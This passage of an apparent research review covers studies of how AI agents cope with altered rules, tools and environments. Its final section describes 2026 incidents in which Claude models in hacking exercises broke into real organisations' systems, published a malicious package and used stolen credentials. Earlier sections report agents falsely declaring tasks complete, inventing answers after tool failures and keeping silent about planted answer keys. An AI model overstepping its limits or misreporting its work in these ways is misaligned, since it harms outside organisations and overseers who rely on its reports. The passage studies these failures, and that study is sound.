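Delfosse and colleagues selected the 15 games for variations on which most programs did worse and on which the researchers expected people to do at least as well as before. The size of the gap therefore doesn't show how a trained program would do on a variation picked at random. But all the programs also did worse on a broader set of about 30 variations of 17 games. IMPALA's typical score there was still above that of expert human players, so a program can lose a large share of its score and still play well.

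These game players differ from general language models in ways that limit the comparison. Each one learned a single game whose rules never changed during training, so it was never rewarded for checking them. Nobody can tell it about a change, so it can't be tested with the change disclosed. It also doesn't write out reasoning in which it could notice a conflict. A language model has read about chess variants, stopped cars and much else, and can follow a new rule stated in a sentence.

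The distinction between habit and lack of skill also only partly applies to a program like the Pong player, which never learned to follow the ball. When the opponent's paddle stops being a guide, the program has no other skill to use. Its failure shows how training on a cue that is always reliable can produce a strong player with the wrong skill. Supervisors of language-model agents usually need to know whether an agent with the right skill will fail to use it, and the Pong player's failure doesn't show this.

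The opposite contrast also appears in chess. The small network nearly always made legal moves from shuffled starting positions, while GPT-4 could barely judge whether moves were legal with two kinds of pieces swapped. But the network received the full board before every move, whereas GPT-4 had to work out the position from a list of moves, so some of its errors may have come from losing track of the board.

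### Invented physical laws

The puzzles stated the changed condition in the question, but for the three invented worlds described earlier, Zhang gave models a list of observations and left them to work out the laws. In the first world, force is proportional to speed, so a block moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops when the pulling stops. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because that is its nature. In the third, Decay World, everything measurable shrinks by 1% per second.

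Each trial had four stages. The model derived rules from 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, rewrote them so that someone else could apply them, used them to predict new situations, and checked its own work for errors. Each stage ran in a new session, with only the written results carried over. A trial passed only if the model succeeded at the first three stages and, in the first two worlds, also organized its rules well.

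| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force proportional to speed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The totals overstate how much the models relied on ordinary physics. In the first world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials and failed three of them only because its rules were repetitive or badly organized. Zhang reports that Gemini brought back ordinary mechanics in four of its five trials there. Yet in three of those four, its later predictions were correct, which would be surprising if it had been using the ordinary law. Gemini may have understood how things moved in that world but described it badly.

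The influence of ordinary physics is clearer in Aristotle's world. Claude predicted that a feather in a chamber without air would fall straight down. Aristotle's rules don't allow such a chamber, so the right response was to reject the question. Claude had also written that it would not "silently import" the standard answer about feathers and iron balls. This counted against it because it showed that the model had that answer in mind. That seems harsh, since a person reasoning within a theory they know to be false would probably have the standard answer in mind too.

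Each Decay World trial included four numerical predictions, 60 in total. All 60 had the right direction, and 37 also had the right size. The other 23 had a size taken from ordinary physics. In those 23, the model usually assumed that energy was the quantity that shrank by 1% per second and calculated the other quantities from that.

For example, suppose a weight on a spring swings 10 cm to each side. If this distance shrinks by 1% per second, it will be 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7 cm, after 100 seconds. In ordinary physics, the energy of the swing is proportional to the square of this distance, so a model that shrinks the energy by 1% per second gets 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6.1 cm. The model correctly makes the swing shrink, but uses a formula from ordinary physics to calculate by how much.

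The perfect record on direction is less impressive than it sounds, because everything in Decay World shrinks. The score of 0 out of 15 is partly due to the strict passing rule, which requires all four predictions to be right. If a model gets 62% of single predictions right and its errors are independent, it will pass only about 14% of the time.

The models were bad at finding their own mistakes. In 30 of the 45 trials, at least one of the first three stages contained an error, and in 22 of these the model's review claimed that there was none. This happened in 5 of the 6 trials with errors in the first world, 7 of 9 in Aristotle's and 10 of 15 in Decay World. Some of the errors broke the test's own rules, such as a ban on certain scientific words, and a reviewer might not regard these as mistakes. But the reviews also missed wrong predictions. Reviewing the work in a new session, without the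 earlier reasoning, was evidently not enough to make the model question the assumptions still in its written work.

Zhang's models were asked to find the rules, whereas the rooms of LongChang, the simulation by Yang and colleagues, test whether a model will look for an altered law unprompted. In one room, an object four times as heavy as another falls with half the acceleration. A model's report counts as a discovery only if it states the altered law correctly, including when it applies, and supports it with experiments.

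GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, which is 7 of 42. The other 11 models made none.

In one room, a constant force pushes a red ball north, but the force pauses for a while whenever someone pushes or throws an object. GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-3.7-Flash each had a run in this room, and both saw the ball start moving again without an obvious cause. GPT-6-Astra postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay, checked whether pushing the blue ball also reset it, and found the law. Gemini-3.7-Flash carried on with its plan and did not use this evidence.

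A model could score 0% and still have noticed something. Claude Opus 5 stated the right law in 16.7% of its runs, almost as often as GPT-6-Astra (19.0%), but none of its reports had adequate evidence. Nearly all of GPT-6-Astra's reports were well supported, but many were incomplete. In a room where red balls attract each other, one of its reports established the attraction between the balls the model had tested, but not how it changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls. That report would still have been enough for a supervisor who wants an agent to report anything odd.

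Other tests tell the model from the start to look for a law, so they can't show whether it would have noticed that there was one to find. Yang and colleagues name three such tests, including DiscoverPhysics, which uses simulated particles. Measuring how much a model's score depends on noticing requires running it in the same rooms with and without the instruction, which Yang and colleagues tried with GPT-6-Astra. Comparing its scores in DiscoverPhysics and LongChang wouldn't measure this, because the worlds and the scoring also differ.

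### Habit or lack of skill?

A model that acts on the usual version of a task and a model that can't do the altered version will both score badly. But they should respond differently to other changes, and some of these studies include the comparison needed to tell them apart.

| Comparison | If the model lacks the skill | If it acts on the usual version |
|---|---|---|
| The altered task is easier than the base task | Accuracy should rise | Accuracy may fall |
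| The model remembers the original better | No reason for it to do worse on the altered version | It should do worse on the altered version |
| The model has more time to reason | Accuracy should rise or stay the same | Accuracy may fall |
| The model learns that something has changed | Accuracy should change little | Accuracy should rise |

The simplified riddles and puzzles pass the first test. Claude Opus 4.6 can explain how three fish are enough for two fathers and two sons, so it is hard to believe that it lacks the skill to explain how four are enough. Fascendini and colleagues found that models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because when the literal answer is obvious, almost any wrong answer has to come from looking for something cleverer.

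The strongest evidence for habit comes from the second comparison. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The closer the continuation was to the real text, the better the model presumably remembered the riddle. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure multiplied the odds of solving the original by 1.43 and the odds of solving its altered twin by 0.76. General skill, an easy subject or clear wording should help with both versions, whereas a habit would help with the original and cause errors on the twin. This is a correlation, and the most famous riddles might differ from the rest in some other way. But it compares riddles as well as models, so it doesn't depend on one model that happens to remember many riddles and also make many mistakes.

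Tests of extended reasoning give similar evidence, though with exceptions. Jang and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on the altered puzzles with extended reasoning turned off and on. It solved 67.7% with it off and 37.2% with it on, even though it discussed the changed condition more often in its written reasoning when it was on (96% of attempts, up from 84%). The model therefore had the skill to solve many of the puzzles it got wrong with extended reasoning on. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well either way, and QwQ-32B, a model trained for long reasoning, solved more of the puzzles than the ordinary model it was trained from.

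In a more informative experiment, Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words, and made it answer. Its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5% on altered competition problems but fell from 72.8% to 28.7% on the originals. The altered problems may have needed less reasoning, but that alone wouldn't explain why additional reasoning lowered accuracy. It probably gave the model room to return to solving the familiar problem.

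The study by Wu and colleagues is less able to separate the two explanations, because most of the altered tasks were no easier than the originals. The correlation between the two scores also shows that skill mattered. Wu and colleagues note that GPT-4's accuracy fell more slowly with longer sums in base 10 than in other bases, and they attribute this to memorization. Long practice would have the same effect, because someone who has added in base 10 all their life makes few mistakes per digit, so their accuracy also falls more slowly as the numbers get longer.

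Decay World probably involves both. The wrong sizes point to a particular formula from ordinary physics, which random miscalculation would not produce. But the same models made no such slip in 45 predictions in the world where force is proportional to speed. They could set ordinary physics aside when one strange rule applied to one kind of motion, but not reliably when a rule covered springs, heat, spinning tops and orbits at once. In three trials the model wrote down an acceptable set of rules for Decay World and still failed at the prediction stage, which resembles the cases where an agent explains a change but doesn't act on it. A tester could find out how much is habit by stating the 1% rule in the prompt, naming the quantities it applies to, and asking for the same predictions.

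Most failures in LongChang seem to have causes other than habit. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra that the laws might differ from ordinary physics, asked it to find any that did and gave it a clue about each room, its discovery rate rose from 16.7% (7 of 42 runs) to 28.6% (12 of 42). The difference could be chance, and the model still failed in 30 runs despite being told what kind of thing to look for. These instructions and clues remove the need to suspect that something is unusual, but they aren't a full disclosed version, since stating the law would give away the answer.

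Other experiments with GPT-6-Astra support the same conclusion. When it could no longer build its own measuring devices, its discovery rate was only 4.8%, so being able to test an idea mattered about as much as getting the hint. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 made no difference, because the model stopped after about 40 turns either way, sometimes with questions still open. An agent that stops early may accept an ordinary explanation too readily, or it may be bad at judging when an investigation is finished. Only the notes it wrote before stopping could show which, because the discovery rate is the same in both cases.

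## Results with altered software, tools and APIs

In the tests that Singh and colleagues built with AGNI, seven models lost between 29% and 41% of their successes, depending on the set of tasks, when one assumption was false. This happened even though an agent working on a computer can easily check most of its assumptions, for example by listing a folder, reading a setting or running a program again. Such checks don't help with a riddle, so agents might be expected to cope better with altered software than language models do with altered riddles.

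### Command-line tasks with one false assumption

The tasks came from Endless Terminals, a large collection made for training agents; TB-Lite, a set for quick comparisons; and Terminal-Bench 2. The table shows success rates on the base tasks and then on their altered versions.

| Model | Endless Terminals (140 pairs) | TB-Lite (118 pairs) | Terminal-Bench 2 (87 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
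| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1% → 53.4% | 63.6% → 37.6% | 56.2% → 39.8% |

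The average adaptation gap was 30.7 percentage points on Endless Terminals, 26.0 on TB-Lite and 16.5 on Terminal-Bench 2. Terminal-Bench 2 has the hardest base tasks, and its gap was smaller partly because the models solved fewer of those tasks to begin with. Lower base success doesn't fully explain the difference, because the relative loss was also smallest there (29%, against 37% on Endless Terminals and 41% on TB-Lite). The sets differ in their changes as well as their tasks, so these figures don't show that agents adapt better on harder tasks.

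Success on base tasks did not reliably predict success on altered ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the base tasks and almost 13 points worse on the altered ones, though the base-task difference is small enough to be noise. Terminal-Bench 2 shows a clearer reversal, with GPT-5.4-mini 10 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on base tasks and 7 points behind it on altered ones. Still, Mistral-Large-3 came last in every column, and GPT-5.5 was always first or practically tied for first.

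Most of the loss on Endless Terminals occurred because the agents weren't told about the change. Disclosing it recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, or roughly 22 of the 31 points. Singh and colleagues report disclosure results only for this set, so the share could be different for the harder tasks.

The agents that adapted best, GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on altered tasks than on base tasks. GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4.20 and Mistral-Large-3 took less than one more. Kimi-2.6 stopped after a failed or incomplete step in 11% of its runs on altered tasks, and Mistral-Large-3 did so in 31%.

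One such run came from a task to repair pip, Python's package installer. In the base task, the agent only has to restore some missing files, while the altered task adds a line to pip's settings that stops it from looking up packages online. One run of GPT-OSS-120B restored pip, saw that installation still failed, read the settings and removed the line. It then installed a package to confirm the repair. Another run of the same model restored pip and got the same kind of error, but blamed the Python version without checking. It declared the repair complete, although pip still couldn't install anything.

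An agent doesn't always need to find the exact cause of a failure to work around it. In another altered task, an invisible character at the end of a script's first line stopped the script from starting. GPT-5.4-mini guessed that the first line or the line endings were at fault, never looked for the character, and started the script in a way that skips the first line. It passed all 15 tests.

### Answers left in plain view

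AGNI's changes block the usual route to a goal. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) instead made tasks much easier by planting a complete solution to every task in three existing benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench and in SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs in software projects, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday jobs such as sending messages through simulated apps, it was an extra command, described in the help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

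They counted a discovery when the file or command appeared in the output of something the agent ran, and an interaction when one of the agent's own commands referred to it. Simply reading the file therefore counted as an interaction. Each model attempted each task ten times. The last column below is the interaction rate divided by the discovery rate.

| Benchmark | Model | Discovered | Interacted | Interactions per discovery |
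|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| | Command A Reasoning | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| | Command A Reasoning | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| | Command A Reasoning | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

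Command A Reasoning is a model from the company Cohere, tested here after extra training on terminal tasks.

The agents usually found the solution. On Terminal-Bench, two of the three models used it in most of the runs that found it, but on AppWorld hardly any run did. The instructions may explain part of this difference, because the Terminal-Bench prompt told agents to investigate every file they discovered. The SWE-bench and AppWorld results are therefore better evidence of what agents do unprompted.

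In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b had to text the user's roommates and friends who had no account with the payment app Venmo. It listed the available apps in its reasoning, with "solution" between a notes app and a bill-splitting app. Then it read the help text for the phone app.

gpt-oss-120b would have passed more Terminal-Bench tasks if it had used the planted solution. It passed 44.5% of the tasks without the solution file and 55.9% with it, but 81.7% when the prompt told it to find the file and run it. On SWE-bench Verified, the planted file raised its success rate by only one point.

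An agent that leaves the file alone can still solve the task in the usual way, so it isn't making a default error in the strict sense. The situation resembles the critical problems in Luchins's water-jar experiments, where the long method still worked and people overlooked the short one. The study therefore measures whether agents use surprising evidence when they don't have to. An agent that ignores an unexpected solution might still respond to an unexpected error message.

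### Honesty, caution or inattention?

An agent might also have good reasons to leave a planted answer alone. Using it could be cheating, particularly in a task that looks like an exam, and an unexplained script could be a trap. If these were the agents' reasons, a low interaction rate would be a sign of good behaviour.

Engländer and colleagues looked for such reasons in the runs where gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 discovered the solution but didn't use it. They used GLM-4.7 as the judge. For the three turns after each time the agent saw the solution, it read the agent's reasoning and actions and put the run into one of five categories.

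| What the agent did | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned the solution | 50.0% / 75.7% | 96.8% / 98.5% | 78.3% / 99.6% |
| Mentioned it and moved on | 44.6% / 19.5% | 0.8% / 0.5% | 21.0% / 0.2% |
| Suspected a trap | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Preferred its own approach | 4.9% / 1.8% | 2.4% / 0.9% | 0.7% / 0.2% |
| Planned to use it but didn't | 0.6% / 3.1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

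In each cell, the first figure is for gpt-oss-120b and the second for GLM-4.7.

These results are good evidence that the agents weren't avoiding the solution for fear of a trap, since that worry would probably have appeared in their written reasoning at least occasionally. They are weaker evidence on whether honesty was the reason, because the judge had no category for an agent that thought using the solution would be cheating. The judge could have classified such a run as "preferred its own approach" or "mentioned it and moved on", and gpt-oss-120b mentioned the file and moved on in 44.6% of the Terminal-Bench cases. The judge also had only the written reasoning to go on, and GLM-4.7 judged some of its own runs. Engländer and colleagues checked 50 of the classifications by hand and found that the quoted evidence was correct in all of them, but this check can't reveal a reason that the agent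 never wrote down.

In another experiment, the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to find the solution file and run it, and the model did so in 95% of runs. This shows that the model was able to use the file, but not that it was dishonest, because the instruction gave it permission and an honest agent would have done the same.

Changing the file's name provides a better test. An agent that avoids answer keys should be wary of solution.sh but not of README.md, the usual name for a project's introduction. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 37.1% of runs when the file was called solution.sh and 37.5% when it was called README.md. The word "solution" doesn't seem to have deterred it. The prompt had also told it to investigate all the files it found, so opening this one was part of its instructions. The objection is harder to dismiss in AppWorld, where the help text made it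 obvious that the command would reveal the answer.

The agent's silence matters to a supervisor whether the agent overlooked the answer key or chose not to use it. An agent that finds an answer key and decides against using it should ideally report this, but in at least half of the cases where an agent found the solution and didn't use it, its reasoning never mentioned the solution. To distinguish inattention from reluctance to cheat, a tester could plant information that is clearly fair to use, such as a colleague's note that the database has moved to a new address. AGNI's tasks already avoid this ambiguity, because noticing that a log file is in UTF-16 is clearly not cheating.

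### Tools that differ from training or from their documentation

An API (application programming interface) is the set of calls through which one program uses another. A software update can change a call's name, its parameters or the kind of result it returns. An agent may then go wrong by using the API as it learned to in training, even though the current documentation describes something else. It may also follow documentation that no longer matches the API. These errors need opposite corrections, because the agent should trust the documentation more in the first case and less in the second.

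Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, studied outdated habits by creating them. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer map queries and do calculations with a fixed set of tools. One copy learned by imitating successful runs and another by reinforcement learning. Once the models had mastered the tasks, the researchers altered the tools and described the changes in the documentation or in a tool's reply:

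| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| The name | A tool gets a random name such as Tool_2A3D but does the same job |
| The permitted use | A tool keeps its familiar name, but its description forbids using it |
| The behaviour | A tool that multiplied a value by 0.5 now multiplies it by 0.1 |
| The order | Tool A now needs a result from tool B, where B used to need one from A |
| The recommended tool | A reply states that the tool is obsolete and suggests another |

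After 800 training steps, the imitation-trained model's accuracy was lower than on ordinary tasks by 50.4 points when a familiar tool was forbidden, 45.3 points when a reply recommended another tool, and 28.0 points when the order was reversed. Before training, the drops were 29.8, 8.5 and 8.5 points. Training probably created habits that failed under these changes. However, the untrained model was presumably less accurate than the trained one on ordinary tasks, so it had less accuracy to lose.

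A separate test doesn't depend on that starting level. Lv and colleagues made a necessary tool fail permanently and provided no alternative, so the right response was to report that the task couldn't be done. The untrained model did this in 12.2% of cases and the imitation-trained one in 0.2%. The imitation-trained model's examples had all ended in success, and it had apparently learned that every task has an answer.

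The model trained by reinforcement learning relied more on the documentation. It handled changed names, forbidden tools and changed calculations better, but it too did much worse when the order of the tools was reversed. After a permanent error, the imitation-trained model treated the error message as a normal result and gave an answer, while the reinforcement-trained model typically wrote that the tool seemed to be unavailable, then made up an answer anyway. A judge who labelled only whether the agent noticed the fault would rate the reinforcement-trained model well.

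These results come from one small model with narrow training. Larger models are trained on far more varied data, but they can also have strong habits, as GPT-4 did in 2023 with the version of Python that counts list items from one.

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies outdated documentation as one of five kinds of tool fault. Its benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks, each with its own small set of tools. In tasks with "specification drift", a tool no longer matches its description. For example, a field in its output may have a new name, or a quantity may be in different units. Every task still has at least one route to the right answer.

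The twelve models solved between 29.1% (MiniMax-M2.7) and 51.8% (GPT-5.4) of the tasks with specification drift. These rates cover only altered tasks, so they can't be used to calculate adaptation gaps. To compare faulty tools with working ones, Tian and colleagues ran five models on 200 sampled tasks covering all five kinds of fault. The faults lowered accuracy by roughly 35 to 50 points. Default errors explain only part of this drop, because some of the faults are ordinary breakdowns, such as a service that doesn't respond in time, and an agent can fail on those without having assumed anything unreasonable.

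Tian and colleagues also used this sample to test how much agents gain from knowing what is wrong. When an agent failed, they described the fault to it and let it continue. This recovered about 60% to 80% of the lost accuracy, close to the 71.7% that disclosure recovered in AGNI. However, AGNI discloses the change before the agent starts, while ToolBench-X gives the hint only after a failure. Because a second chance could help even without a hint, Tian and colleagues also gave failed agents ten more rounds with no new information. This raised accuracy by only 3.5 to 11.5 points, so most of the gain came from the information rather than the extra rounds. GPT-5.4-mini reached 84.0% with the hint, compared with 52.0% with extra rounds alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.5%, compared with 53.5%.

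After the first failed call, all twelve models most often called the same tool again, doing so in 44% to 76% of runs. Retrying is sensible if the service was briefly unavailable, but useless if a parameter has a new name. The models that retried most included some of the best and worst performers, which fits the idea that success depends on identifying the kind of fault.

Both studies used tools written for the test, and neither tested agents on an update to a real software library. Such an update could be harder than the tests because the agent may have seen the old call thousands of times in training, or easier because a warning may name the new call.

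### Rules that change during a run

AGNI makes its changes before a run starts. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against hidden rules that change halfway through a run.

In one episode, the agent plans production in a factory. For each work order, it can keep the current sequence, rearrange the orders on the line, authorize overtime or move the work elsewhere. It sees eight numbers per order, such as the remaining hours of labour and the trend in the line's output. A hidden rule based on three of these numbers determines how good each choice is. The orders come in twelve batches of eight, and after each batch the agent sees how well its choices did. Between batches, it can test up to 16 invented orders to learn the rule.

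After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. Another number replaces one of the three relevant ones, and one of the remaining two starts to count in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues asked the agent which numbers mattered and in which direction, once just before the change and again at the end.

The agent completed both assessments in 2,037 episodes, and in 36.3% of these it gave the same assessment both times. Because the rule always changed, two identical assessments can't both be right.

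| Model | Same assessment before and after | Right three numbers before the change | Identified the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 12.1% | 43.8% | 19.5% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 21.9% | 38.3% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 29.4% | 46.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.3% | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.2% | 29.1% | 2.4% |
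| GPT-6-Luna | 65.6% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| All | 36.3% | 23.8% | 6.8% |

The 36.3% is hard to interpret without the other columns, because an agent can only hold on to an old rule if it learned that rule in the first place. Llama-3.1-8B changed its assessment in two thirds of its episodes, but it had almost never identified the first rule, so both assessments were probably guesses. There is also no figure for how often assessments change when the rule stays the same, because agents in the unchanged episodes gave only one assessment, at the end. Some of the revisions may be noise.

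GPT-6-Luna's high share may also be due more to not checking for a change than to ignoring evidence of one. It tried only about 23 invented orders or other cases per episode, compared with 88 for Gemini-3.8-Flash. After the rule changed, it repeated fewer than one of its earlier trials on average, while Gemini-3.8-Flash repeated about ten. Repeating an earlier trial directly shows whether the same input now gives a different result.

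The decisions show the effect of the change more directly. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, the six models that had been doing clearly better than chance lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch under the new rule. A drop is unavoidable if the agent has had no chance to learn the new rule. But in the last two batches, after several rounds of feedback, all six still scored 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

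In one GPT-6-Sol run of the factory episode, the agent followed an outdated rule even though its own tests had produced evidence against it. A falling trend in the line's output originally called for stronger intervention, but after the change a rising trend did. The agent tried two invented orders that differed only in this trend, and the results favoured stronger intervention when the trend was rising. Then, for a real order with a steeply falling trend, it chose the strongest intervention and got the worst possible score. In its final assessment, it correctly named the new third number but still gave the old direction for the trend.

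This pattern was common. Across all the models, agents correctly reported 33.5% of the numbers that had entered or left the rule, but only 10.8% of the reversed directions. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because a reversal counted only if the agent had the direction right both before and after the change. Agents may also find it easier to notice that a new factor matters than to question one that seems settled.

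### From failure rates to failures at work

An agent's failure rate at work also depends on how often it meets atypical situations, in which an assumption it relies on is false. Suppose 2% of tasks are atypical and the false assumption causes the agent to fail in 30% of those. The agent then fails this way in 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6%, of all tasks. Over 200 independent tasks, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.994²⁰⁰, or about 70%.

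The studies cited here measure how often agents fail in atypical situations that researchers chose or constructed. None of them measures how often such situations arise. The plausibility ratings for AGNI's changes don't measure this either, since a read-only folder can be plausible and still occur in only one task in a thousand.

The missing rate matters a great deal, as the chance of at least one failure in 200 tasks shows:

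| Share of tasks that are atypical | Agent fails in 10% of them | Agent fails in 30% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4% | 11% |
| 2% | 33% | 70% |
| 10% | 87% | 99.8% |

The 10% column is close to GPT-5.5's adaptation gap on Terminal-Bench 2, and the 30% column is close to the average gap on Endless Terminals. Using the whole gap is slightly pessimistic because some of the failures come from added difficulty. If we count only the 22 points recovered by disclosure as failures to recognize and handle the change, the chance in the middle row falls from 70% to about 59%.

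The calculation also assumes that atypical tasks are scattered at random, but in practice they probably cluster. If the 200 tasks are split evenly across ten servers, and each server has a 2% chance of a fault that affects all its tasks, the expected number of failures is still 1.2, but the chance of at least one failure falls to about 18%. When failures occur, they number six or seven on average. A team could therefore see no errors for months and then several in a day.

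To estimate how often atypical situations arise, reviewers have to examine a random sample of real tasks, including ones that seemed to go well, because counting only reported problems would miss silent failures. The result will also depend on the agent, since agents differ in what they assume. If reviewers found a false assumption in 10 of 500 tasks, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. If the agent failed in 30% of those cases, the chance of at least one failure in 200 tasks would be between 48% and 89%.

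## The 2026 incidents in which Claude took real systems for simulated ones

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents resemble the altered tasks in earlier sections, because one assumption was false and the agents could see evidence against it. But nobody had planned them as a test, so there was no base task or disclosed version to compare them with. Anthropic had to work out afterwards why the models had carried on, and it changed its explanation within six weeks.

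### The first reading

All the exercises were capture-the-flag challenges built by an outside company, Irregular. In these challenges, an agent has to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The prompts set no limits on where the models could look.

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own runs and found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how the three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

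Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued. The fictional company in its exercise shared a name with a real one, and the model found the real company's website after failing to get the flag from the intended target. In all four runs, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real. In two of them, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

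Claude Mythos 5 had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It noticed signs that it was on the real internet and wrote that publishing the package there would then be a real attack and "NOT okay". But it didn't recognize the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and the systems showed the year as 2026, so it concluded again that everything was simulated. The certificates were genuine and the date was correct. A model's training data ends before people start using it, so the true date can look like an invented future date. When 15 outside systems installed the package, the model assumed they were scripted parts of the simulation. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into that company's database.

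The third model, an unreleased research model, stopped its attack after it recognized a real company's name. Its original target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model had reached the internet while looking for it. It spent a long time testing whether this internet was real. The certificates were genuine, but a well-known public data store was missing and some replies seemed too fast. The model decided that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet and that nearby machines were targets for other contestants. It broke into one of them before it recognized the company's name.

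Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which the models themselves would have behaved in ways their developer did not intend. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated. The prompt had ruled out internet access, and such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target was weak evidence that the system was real. Anthropic also found it encouraging that the newest of the three models stopped, but warned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

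### The revised reading

By 31 August, Anthropic suspected that the set-up was only part of the cause, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named "motivated reasoning" as one of two likely alignment failures. In the full assessment, released on 9 September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

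The new assessment identifies two problems. The first is "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's own actions. The second is "recklessness", which means continuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic still found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the exercises or tried to hide what they did.

It also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed, as did seven later attempts. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine. The model never called the environment simulated in its reasoning, but it treated the attacked systems as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and raised the possibility that they belonged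 to someone unconnected with the exercise in only 1%. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

Part of the evidence for biased reasoning comes from showing a model the same observations out of context. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probably real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way, attributed 72% to the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%. For the research model's period of testing, the share judged probably real was 66% out of context and 31% in the original run.

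Mythos 5 was therefore capable of recognizing the evidence. But the comparison exaggerates the bias, because the fresh copies had not read that there was no internet access, and they were asked the question directly. A model with good reason to expect a simulation should interpret a single odd result differently from a model without such a reason.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prompt makes a model 99% sure that its environment is sealed, and each new observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one such observation, the probability that the internet is real is only 2%. After ten independent ones, it is 91%. The prompt could therefore justify dismissing a few such observations, but not dozens. The observations aren't fully independent, though, because a sufficiently thorough simulation would reproduce them all. An agent that takes this possibility seriously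 needs to look for a test that would distinguish such a simulation from the real internet. The research model tried to find one, but Mythos 5 never tested the question systematically.

Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems as the run went on, even though the evidence that the internet was real grew. Anthropic measured this by pausing the transcript at many points and asking the model about it. Soon after the model had committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. That share fell to about 15% over the next 180 or so actions and was near zero when the model published the package.

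### What happened when the evidence changed

Anthropic tested whether the stated belief caused the actions by editing the transcripts and letting the models continue from the edited point. The section on scoring describes this kind of causal test.

For Mythos 5, they chose one point where the model was still exploring and another where it was about to commit to publishing the package. They changed the preceding tool results, or added new ones, to make the environment look more clearly real or more clearly simulated. The model then took five more turns.

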